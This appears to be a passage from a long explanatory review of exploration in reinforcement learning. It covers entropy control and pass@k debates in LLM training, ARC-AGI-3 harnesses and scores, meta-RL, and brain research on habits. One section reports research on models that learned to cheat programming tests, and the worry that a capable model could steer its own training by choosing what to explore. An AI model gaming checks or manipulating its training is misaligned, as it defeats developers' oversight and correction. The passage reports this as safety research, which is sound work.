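Preventing collapse can also lead to the opposite problem, which *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls entropy explosion. The answers become so random that the noise overwhelms the learning signal. In the paper's experiments, DAPO's higher limit prevented the early collapse but not a later stall. Between steps 80 and 200, words that often mark a change of direction, such as "wait" and "perhaps", gave way to stock openings such as "so" and "let". In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports similar problems with an agent that learned to use a search engine. Its entropy collapsed at step 30 in the first version and exploded in the second and third.

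A controller that can move entropy in both directions might avoid both problems. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*, built one from two rules:

1. If no answer in the ordinary group is correct, the model writes a larger group at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Training uses only the successful answers from this second group.
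2. The program stores recent good answers and trains on them again at regular intervals. This makes them more probable and lowers entropy.

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5, for example, lowers the odds of a 90% token over a 1% token from 90:1 to about 20:1. The temperature stays the same on problems the model already solves, so extra randomness doesn't make its answers worse there. Like Go-Explore, the rule forces exploration at selected points and leaves the rest of the behaviour unchanged.

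This method averaged 53.6% on seven text benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter maths model, compared with 50.3% for GRPO and 51.8% for DAPO. With an 8-billion-parameter general model, it averaged 46.6%, compared with 45.2% for GRPO. The gains are consistent but small, and generating the extra answers takes more computing time. If a problem is so hard that every answer in the larger group is also wrong, the model still learns nothing from it.

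### Which kind of variety matters?

All these remedies treat entropy as a measure of exploration. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, argue that the total says little about how usefully a model explores. If p is the share of correct answers to a problem, the entropy over complete answers splits exactly into three parts:

total entropy = uncertainty about success + p × entropy among correct answers + (1 − p) × entropy among wrong answers.

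Only the middle part can reflect different ways of solving the problem, and some of its variety is just different wording. One model might always be right and use two methods equally often. Another might be right half the time, always by the same method, and make the same mistake the other half. If differences in wording are ignored, both have an entropy of 0.69. A remedy that brought a third model to the same entropy might have made it like either of these two.

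Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six training methods and found that ranking the methods by entropy did not match ranking them by accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its two models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. Another, Clip-Cov, gave the 3-billion-parameter model one of the lowest entropies but the best average score. In every final model they compared, entropy per token was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones, so much of the measured uncertainty came from failures. Every trained model they could measure had also lost some variety in its ways of solving problems correctly. They found signs that models that kept more of this variety solved more problems over many attempts, but they call this result exploratory. They ran each training method only once per model size, so small differences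 between methods may be due to chance.

In one of these runs, Clip-Cov's 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so almost all of them failed. Recovery was hard because nearly every group of answers scored all zeros, which left no advantages to learn from.

### One attempt or a hundred

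Researchers can measure the loss of variety more directly by giving a model several attempts at each problem. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second.

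| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the first problem | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Success rate on the second problem | 0.02 | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.26 | 0.475 |
| Average pass@4 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| Average pass@100 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The trained model is nearly twice as good on a single attempt, but the original model does better at four attempts and much better at a hundred. GRPO can produce this result without directly penalising the second problem's solution. Most groups for that problem contain no success, so they give no training signal, but updates from the first problem change the same network. If the first problem rewards a standard method and the second needs an unusual one, these updates can make the unusual method rarer on all problems.

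In practice, nobody knows p. When c of n sampled answers are correct, researchers estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With 2 correct answers out of 64, this gives a pass@8 of 0.24.

Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone asking for medical advice gets one answer, so pass@1 matters. If a program can check every attempt, as with a formal proof, one success in a thousand attempts may be enough.

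### Does the training find anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on maths, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when given many. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. During training, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The base models also gave reasonable probabilities to the trained models' reasoning, which suggests that training made existing solutions more frequent and added no new ones.

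A base model could be getting the right final answer by luck. To test this, Yue and colleagues read each model's answers to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The base model had produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the base model's lead on GSM8K. They also found that a model could acquire new reasoning patterns by imitating a stronger model's answers, so the limit does not seem to come from the network itself.

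The ProRL paper, which introduces a longer training method, is more optimistic. It argues that the pattern appears mainly in fields such as maths, where base models have already had a lot of practice, and that reinforcement learning can add substantial abilities elsewhere. The method combines GRPO with DAPO's higher limit and dynamic sampling. It also penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaces that copy with a newer one so that the penalty doesn't tie the model to its starting point.

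Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version of the trained model and its base model found 2,388 of the same correct solutions. The trained model also found 48 that the base model missed, but lost 175 that the base model found. It gained 39 and lost 113 outside maths, and gained 9 and lost 62 in maths. Gains were relatively more common outside maths, as ProRL's developers would expect, but losses outnumbered gains in both areas. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, and the trained model solved 25.

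Larger models lost much less. One with 14 billion parameters gained 16 solutions and lost 23. On a few tasks, including some graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL clearly solved problems that its base model could not. Wu and colleagues also found that the entropy per token sometimes rose while the variety of final answers fell, which supports Yu and colleagues' doubts about entropy as a measure.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so strictly speaking, training never makes an impossible solution possible. Wu and colleagues therefore ask whether a solution is likely enough to appear in a realistic number of attempts. By this standard, training could add abilities by combining steps. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will get all five right about once in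 100,000 attempts. If easier problems first teach it to get each step right 80% of the time, it will reach the full solution in about a third of attempts. Whether this happens depends on whether the training problems reward the separate steps.

Multi-stage tasks are a natural place to look for such gains. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that an agent must search a small collection of texts to answer. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, the agent must first look up the director and then use that name in a second search. More attempts can't replace the second search, so the measure PASS@(k,T) limits both the number of attempts, k, and the number of searches in each attempt, T.

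The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 200 questions. Given 64 attempts per question, with up to five searches in each, the trained model solved 81 of 100 new two-stage questions, compared with 77 for the base model. On a single attempt it did slightly worse, solving 33.5% against the base model's 36.3%. Yue and colleagues found the reverse. Variety did not shrink, as the trained model used an average of 45.5 different series of searches per question, compared with 40.1 for the base model.

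Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent could do, but the numbers are small. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and failed one that the base model solved. If each of those six questions were equally likely to favour either model, the trained model would do at least this well 11% of the time. On 100 maths problems, which the training did not cover, each model solved three that the other didn't. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that the base model can't solve a question, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail 64 times in a row more than half the time. The researchers' own explanation is that training shifted probability towards search strategies the base model already had, and improved how the agent used what it found.

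The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A copy of the model that learned from expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved 73 of the new ones, and its variety fell to 14.7 series of searches per question. The model trained with GRPO solved nine questions that this copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. Learning from its own attempts therefore preserved more useful variety than copying a single expert solution. An extra reward for retrieving new combinations of texts did not help, since the model trained with it solved four questions that the base model missed but missed three that the base model solved.

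In 2026, AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics, so they evidently aren't limited to solutions that people had already written down. But these discoveries don't settle the dispute, because they don't isolate the effect of this kind of training. The base model's size, the number of attempts, the tools and the way several agents share the work may all have contributed. A fair test would give the base model the same tools and as many attempts as the trained one. The studies by Yue, Wu and Zhai come closer to such a test, but they used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to much larger ones.

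### Exploring motives as well as answers

Some AI safety researchers argue that training explores motives as well as actions. They use "motive" to mean a stable feature inside the model that influences its behaviour across many situations, without assuming that the model feels anything. The reward depends only on what the model does, so a coding model that passes the tests gets the same reward whether it was trying to write a good program or trying to satisfy the checker by any means. Training then strengthens whichever motive happened to be active, and the difference may show only later, when the two motives lead to different actions.

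Developers already have a strong reason to improve how models explore actions, because doing so makes the models more capable. They have less reason to care about the motive behind a good answer, so these researchers want safety work to pay more attention to motives. They also think developers might be able to encourage a better motive without lowering the reward, because many motives can produce the same well-rewarded action. A ban on certain actions, by contrast, can block the way to a high reward, and training then favours any behaviour that gets around the ban.

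There is some evidence for this. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved worse in unrelated tests, and this effect changed when the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable. The instructions hardly changed what the models did during training, so they may have affected how the behaviour generalised by changing the motive behind it. No experiment has yet cleanly separated this explanation from others, such as a change in which actions the models tried. Another worry is that a sufficiently capable model could influence what it learns by choosing what to explore.

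## ARC-AGI-3: exploring an unfamiliar game without retraining

Reinforcement learning changes a network's weights over thousands or even billions of attempts, but a person can often work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game in a few minutes. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests whether AI systems can do this too. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games built by the foundation's own studio. Of these, 25 are public and the rest are hidden from developers.

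At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, this can be one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object on the screen they move, or what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. To rule out success by luck, the designers took a million random steps in each game and required every level after the first to stay unsolved.

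### Every action counts

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed it. A system that completes the level scores

(human actions / system's actions)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%. Official runs stop at five times the human baseline, or 50 actions here, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. An unfinished level scores zero.

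Just two extra actions on a ten-action level lower the score to 69%. In a bandit problem, trying an inferior option loses only the difference between two rewards, but here every move uses a full action, whether or not it reveals anything, and undoing it uses another. An agent that visited every corner of the screen for novelty might learn all the rules and still score almost nothing.

Useful exploration is still worthwhile, because the human players had to explore too. It is most worthwhile on the early levels, which count for less of the score. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a six-level game the first level counts for 1/21 of the score and the last for 6/21. Using twice as many actions as the human baseline lowers the game's score by about 4 percentage points on the first level and 21 on the last. The action count excludes reasoning and tool use, so a system can take an hour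 to choose its next experiment without lowering its score.

### Learning how to explore from many tasks

A network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour, because its input can include a record of what has happened so far. If the record shows that the left key moved the blue square, the same weights can produce a different next move than they would without it. The network must have learned beforehand how to use such a record.

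In 2016, Duan, Schulman and colleagues proposed training a network on many tasks so that it learns how to explore new ones. Their method, RL² ("RL squared"), works as follows:

1. A program draws a new task, such as a bandit problem with new success rates or a new maze.
2. The network plays several episodes of this task. It receives its previous action and reward as input, and its memory carries over from one episode to the next.
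3. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all these episodes.
4. The program clears the network's memory and draws another task.

Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.6, and another gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. For a single choice, the known option is better, because the unknown one averages 0.5. Over two choices, taking the known option twice gives 1.2. Trying the unknown option first gives 0.5 on average. The second choice then gives 1 if the unknown option proved better, or 0.6 from the known option if it didn't, for an average of 0.8. The average total is 1.3, so training the network on the total reward teaches it to explore.

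On small bandit problems, the trained network did about as well as the Gittins index and Thompson sampling. It did worse than the Gittins index on the largest problem, which had 50 options and 500 choices. In mazes, it usually reached the target faster in the second episode than in the first, but sometimes it did not retain the target's location.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) applied the same idea on a far larger scale in 2023. It trained in a simulated 3D world on an enormous number of tasks, many with hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. On new tasks that people had designed, AdA improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players. In both systems, a slow, higher-level training process determines how the agent explores, but this process ends before the agent meets a new task. If the task is unlike any in training, the agent may explore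 it badly.

### Language models on bandit problems

Early language models had no such training in exploration, and they explored poorly in tests on bandit problems. In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues described a bandit problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and gave them the results of their earlier choices. Only one of the combinations of model and prompt they tried explored reliably. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that told the model to reason step by step and listed each option's average reward and number of tries, calculated by a separate program. In many other runs, the model early on stopped choosing the best option and never returned to it, much like a greedy learner.

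A year later, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 2 models often reasoned correctly about the problem but didn't act on that reasoning. One model calculated upper confidence bounds correctly in 87% of its explanations. Even after a correct calculation, it chose the option with the best average so far 58% of the time and the one with the highest bound only 21% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more. Forcing them to try every option once at the start helped even more, so the models could use the information but didn't gather it without being made to.

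These models are now several generations old. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies the RL² approach to newer ones. The model makes several attempts at the same task, writes a reflection after each and reads it before the next. Training rewards an early attempt when later ones succeed, so a failure that reveals something useful can still earn reward. Performance was 11% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% higher in Minesweeper and 19% higher in a simulated web shop.

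### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The first successful ARC-AGI-3 programs relied more on search than on reasoning, trying as many actions as possible to find a solution. In a preview competition in mid-2025, the winning program, from the company Tufa Labs, used a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had visited, a little like Go-Explore's archive. They scored 12.58% and 6.71%, respectively, on three hidden games.

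Language models did much worse when the full benchmark appeared. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best score on the hidden games was 0.51% at launch in March 2026 and 7.78% in July, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by two models from the months in between, both still below 1%. The models often noticed what an action did but failed to fit it into a general rule, or mistook the game for a familiar one. They could also finish an early level without learning anything that helped on the next.

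Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%. By September, the score depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

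The table combines the highest scores in ARC Prize's list of results with later standard-harness scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
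| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This figure is presumably from the runs with the adapter, since a system that efficient could hardly score as low as 62.7%. The best models can therefore explore these games at least as efficiently as people do when their software preserves their earlier reasoning.

The prize competition is harder because entries can run for at most nine hours on a single graphics processor with no internet access, which rules out the largest models. "The Duck" from Tufa Labs, a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code, won ARC Prize's first milestone award, for entries up to the end of June, with a score of 1.21%. ARC Prize scheduled the final results for 4 December. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won again with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remained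 unclaimed.

### Remembering why it made a move

Suppose a model presses the left key to check whether it controls the blue square. If the harness deletes the model's reasoning after each turn, the model can see that the square moved, but not why it pressed the key or what it planned to do next. It has to work out the game again every turn and may repeat the experiment.

OpenAI found this problem when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, although the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. At one character per cell, a record of that length holds at most 42 screens. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping the oldest messages,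 used compaction, which replaces an overlong record with a summary. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. Every game counts as solvable by people because at least two of ten testers finished it, but many testers gave up or used more actions than the baseline. A score of 100% therefore means matching successful players rather than the average person.

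OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score suggested, but the later results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. With the standard harness, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost from $48,000 to $26,000, because the model solved the games in fewer moves. With the adapter, the model scored 98.4% at medium effort and 98.6% at maximum. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Much of the extra reasoning in the standard harness apparently went into recovering what the model had already worked out.

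Memory can also be stored in ordinary files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that tests its ideas with short series of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the conversation becomes too long. No weights change in response to the test games, and no trained policy decides when to explore. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

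### Writing the rules as a program

Notes in plain language can be vague, and a model can misread its own notes a hundred moves later. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness that makes the model write its understanding of the game as a program instead:

1. The model writes code that takes the current screen and an action and predicts the next screen.
2. The harness runs this program on every move so far and reports each wrong prediction. The model revises the program until none remain.
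3. The model chooses a target, and a search procedure looks for a series of actions that reaches it inside the program. This uses no actions in the game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. If a screen differs from the prediction, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns control to the model.

In one game, for example, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue when the player stepped on a certain cell. The harness stopped there, and the model had a new rule to add. The target in the third step can be the end of the level or a situation in which the model could test a rule it doesn't yet understand. This allows deep exploration, in which the agent might cross twenty familiar cells to make one informative move.

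The fourth step is a simple higher-level controller. It stops the agent from exploiting a theory that has just failed, but it doesn't choose what to explore. Earlier agents that used prediction errors as a reward could get stuck in front of random noise. Schema uses prediction errors only to interrupt the plan, and in these games the errors have causes that the model can find.

On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, a general programming tool that already allowed it to write notes and run code. In Schema, it scored 99.2% and completed all 183 levels with 57% of the actions in the human baseline. To find out which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines.

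| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checking the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without searching for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| With rules written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| Without stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Three of the reduced versions scored within four points of each other, too close to rank on ten games. Removing the stopping rule caused the largest loss. Without it, the agent took 58% of its actions after a prediction in the same plan had failed. In one level, it assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. It continued for 42 moves after the first sign that this was wrong, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

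A program of the game's rules is less important if the model is strong enough. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, gave the same coding agent different instructions on the public games. All versions could run code, but only some had to maintain such a program.

| Model and reasoning effort | Rules in text | Rules in an unchecked program | Program simplified and checked against past moves |
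|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 74.8% |

The checked program always scored highest, but it beat plain text by only 2 to 13 points and used far more computing resources. Moving from the weakest model setting to the strongest raised the text version's score by 38 points. With GPT-5.5, an unchecked program did worse than text, perhaps because a wrong program can mislead the search for a plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Each version played each game only once, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

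The most valuable part of Schema was requiring the agent to stop a plan when a prediction failed. Rodionov's instructions didn't include this requirement, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Newer models may also do some of what Schema does on their own. GPT-6 Astra didn't have Schema in either its standard or its adapter runs, but ARC Prize observed that it wrote game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves.

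### How much credit belongs to the model?

Newer models, run with roughly the same harness, raised the score on the hidden games from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. Schema raised the scores of four model settings on the public games from 1–20% to 86–99% without changing the models. Either a newer model or a different harness can close most of the gap to 100%, leaving little for the other to add, so no fixed share of the improvement can be credited to the model.

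OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score, which many reports compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW points out that these scores come from two different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the settings and costs are public. Preserving a model's reasoning meets these conditions. It gives the model no hint about the game and only stops the test from erasing its memory.

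Software written for particular games may help a model on those games but not on others. In early tests by the foundation, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one public game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness's designers had worked with three public games, and the software may contain some of their own understanding of them.

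Small differences in set-up can matter as much as a new method. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort finished 15 of the 25 public games when Zeng and colleagues ran it in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. It finished all 25 in Rodionov's text version, which also used Codex but added instructions to keep a written description of the rules and analyse every failure. Part of Schema's advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a weak set-up.

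Two other entries in the competition can be compared because they used the same open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on the same type of processor. Frieder's scored 75.56%, while the one described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) scored 16.53%. Software does not explain the whole gap, because one of the submissions Frieder selected switched after six hours to weights with extra reinforcement learning. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single one.

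Banwait argues that the main obstacle is perception. On the first level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its 200 to 300 actions without success when it received the screen as a list of numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 when it received a picture. This was a single trial, but the explanation is plausible, because a model that can't see a wall has to discover it by walking into it. Poor perception may therefore cause some apparent failures of exploration.

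Models may also have learned to explore such games during training. Developers can generate thousands of imitation games, and the foundation believes that something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks. The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, so memorising solutions wouldn't help much. But practice on imitations could teach a general way of exploring grid puzzles, just as RL² and AdA learned from many related tasks. That would be a real skill, though it might not extend far beyond games of this kind.

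### What turn-based games leave untested

The game does not advance while the model computes its next move. A system that needs several minutes per move would fail in many settings that require faster responses, even if its choice of experiments was excellent. For example, a robot that loses its balance has no time to write a program.

The games are also predictable. If a key moves the square once, it will do so again in the same situation, so a single test can answer a question. But a learner comparing two treatments that succeed 50% and 60% of the time may need hundreds of results to tell which is better. Schema's method would need changes for such a problem. A program that predicts a single definite outcome could not reproduce patient outcomes that depend on chance, and the harness would repeatedly interrupt the plan for no good reason. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore no evidence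 that a model can handle the bandit problems on which GPT-4 struggled.

Mistakes also do little harm. A player who gets stuck can restart the level, which uses up actions but does no lasting damage, and every action counts the same. An agent can therefore touch an unknown object just to see what happens. Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games in which players lose lives for wrong answers. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games and lost 34 lives with Schema, compared with 11 games won and 96 lives lost without it. Testing a theory against past results can thus replace some risky experiments, but the agent still learned some of what it knew by losing lives.

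## The brain: overriding habits and switching to exploration

Every ARC-AGI-3 game is new, so the player has no old routine to unlearn. Animals and people mostly act in familiar situations, where a routine that has worked for years can keep them from trying anything better. Someone who has changed jobs may still take the turn towards the old office. Psychologists call this a habit. A situation triggers a habit because the behaviour brought a reward there before, and the habit changes only slowly when its outcome loses value. Goal-directed behaviour depends instead on what outcome the person expects from an action and how much they want it now.

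Reinforcement learning has a method of calculation to match each. A model-free learner keeps one number for each action in each situation, its estimated value, and corrects it after every try:

new value = old value + α × (reward + value of the next situation − old value).

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, and the term in brackets is the prediction error. Dopamine neurons, which send signals from the midbrain to much of the forebrain, fire in a pattern that resembles this error. A model-based learner remembers where each action leads and works out values when it needs them by searching through possible sequences of actions. DQN is model-free, and R-max is model-based.

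Suppose a rat has to press a lever, then put its head into a food tray to get a pellet worth 1. With α = 0.5 and all values starting at zero, the first pellet raises the value of entering the tray to 0.5 but leaves the value of pressing the lever at zero, because the tray had no value yet when the rat pressed. The second pellet raises the value of pressing to only 0.25. A model-based learner can know after one pellet that the lever leads to food, but it has to repeat the search every time it chooses.

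### Making the reward worthless

Researchers tell the two kinds of control apart with a devaluation test:

1. They train hungry rats to press the lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, they make the pellets unattractive, by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness.
3. They return the rats to the lever and count the presses, without delivering any food.

The third step has no food because a rat that got a nauseating pellet could learn from it to stop pressing. A goal-directed rat immediately presses less, since its search now ends in food it doesn't want. A rat acting from habit keeps pressing, because the lever's stored value is still high and doesn't specify which food the lever delivers.

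Either result can occur, depending on the training. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) collected the evidence and proposed one explanation for all of it.

| Behaviour and training | After devaluation | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lever press, moderate training | Rats press less | The search makes better use of scarce experience |
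| Lever press, extensive training | Rats press as before | The stored value is now accurate, while every step of a search adds error |
| Two actions for two different foods, extensive training | Rats respond less | Experience is spread thinly, so the stored values stay uncertain |
| Entering the food tray, extensive training | Rats enter less | The food is one step away, so the search adds little error |

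The evidence for the last row is weaker than for the others. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues reproduced, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

### Control goes to the less uncertain system

In this proposal, each system estimates the value of an action and its own uncertainty about that value, and the rat acts on the less uncertain estimate. If the search estimates the lever's value at 0.9 with a variance of 0.02, and the stored value is 0.7 with a variance of 0.01, the rat uses 0.7. Uncertainty here means only ignorance about the value, so a rat that knows the exact odds of a reward is not uncertain about a lever's value, even if the lever gives a reward only half the time.

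Neither system ever becomes fully certain, because the world may change and old observations gradually lose relevance. Daw and colleagues simulated both systems on these tasks and reproduced the pattern in the table, though they did not try to match exact response rates. The simulations therefore show that the rule could explain the behaviour, but not that rats calculate variances.

Experiments with brain damage in rats give causal evidence that the goal-directed and habit systems are at least partly separate. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay goal-directed however long they train. This region is the outer upper part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is the main input area of the basal ganglia, a group of areas that help select actions. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex (the inner surface of the front of the brain),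 act from habit even after moderate training. Each system can therefore control behavior when the other is damaged.

Choosing between the systems is different from choosing how much to explore, because a planner can also exploit, and both systems in this model pursue the same rewards. Daw and colleagues mention that uncertainty could also encourage exploration directly, but they left this out of the model. Still, an animal acting out of habit rarely tries alternatives, so interrupting the habit gives it a chance to explore.

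### An arbitrator in the human brain

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, looked for a brain region that does this weighing. Volunteers in a brain scanner moved through a series of rooms on a screen, choosing left or right twice, and collected the coins in the last room. In some rounds, they could exchange only one colour of coin for money, and they learned which colour before the round began. A change of colour favoured planning, because a choice that had paid well for red coins could be useless for blue ones. In other rounds, all colours counted, so repeating what had worked was good enough.

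The researchers also changed how reliably a choice led to a particular room. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) used a similar game and alternated between odds of 90:10 and 50:50. If the error on a move is 1 minus the probability that the player gave to the room they reached, a player who knows the 90:10 odds has an error of 0.1 on 90% of moves and 0.9 on the rest, which averages 0.18. At 50:50 the error is always 0.5, and planning is much less useful.

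The model that best fitted the choices kept a running record of such errors for planning, and another of reward prediction errors for habit. It gave more influence to whichever system had recently predicted better. This method takes much less computation than calculating full probability distributions. Kim and colleagues point out that arbitration has to take little computation, or it would use up the effort that habits save.

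Activity in two regions, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex at the front of the brain, tracked the reliability of each system and the comparison between the two. R&D World's *Pinpointing the brain's arbitrator* (2014) quotes Lee describing the arbitrator as "making decisions about decisions". The link between these regions and the posterior putamen, a part of the striatum whose activity tracked the habitual values, was weaker when planning dominated. The researchers found no such change in the links to areas involved in planning, which suggests that the arbitrator works mainly by holding back the habitual system.

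All of this evidence is correlational. A scanner measures blood flow, and two regions can change together because a third drives both. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) found that disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex shifted people towards model-free choices, while disrupting the left impaired planning only in people with a low working memory capacity. This is causal evidence that planning needs the prefrontal cortex, but it concerns a neighbouring region, and the disruption could have impaired the planner itself and left the arbitrator intact.

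Besides reliability, the complexity of a task affects whether people plan or rely on habit. Kim and colleagues gave 24 people either two or four options at the second choice. Participants planned more when they had four options, although the researchers had expected the harder version to push them towards habit. They fell back on model-free choice only when the game was both complex and unpredictable.

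### Switching a habit off, and then on again

Rats allow a more direct test. In *Reversible online control of habitual behavior by optogenetic perturbation of medial prefrontal cortex*, Smith, Virkud and colleagues (2012) trained rats to run a T-shaped maze in which a cue at the junction signaled whether to turn into one arm for chocolate milk or the other for sugar water. Once this was routine, the researchers paired the milk with a drug that causes nausea. The rats then refused to drink the milk but still ran to its side when cued, so the running was a habit by the devaluation test.

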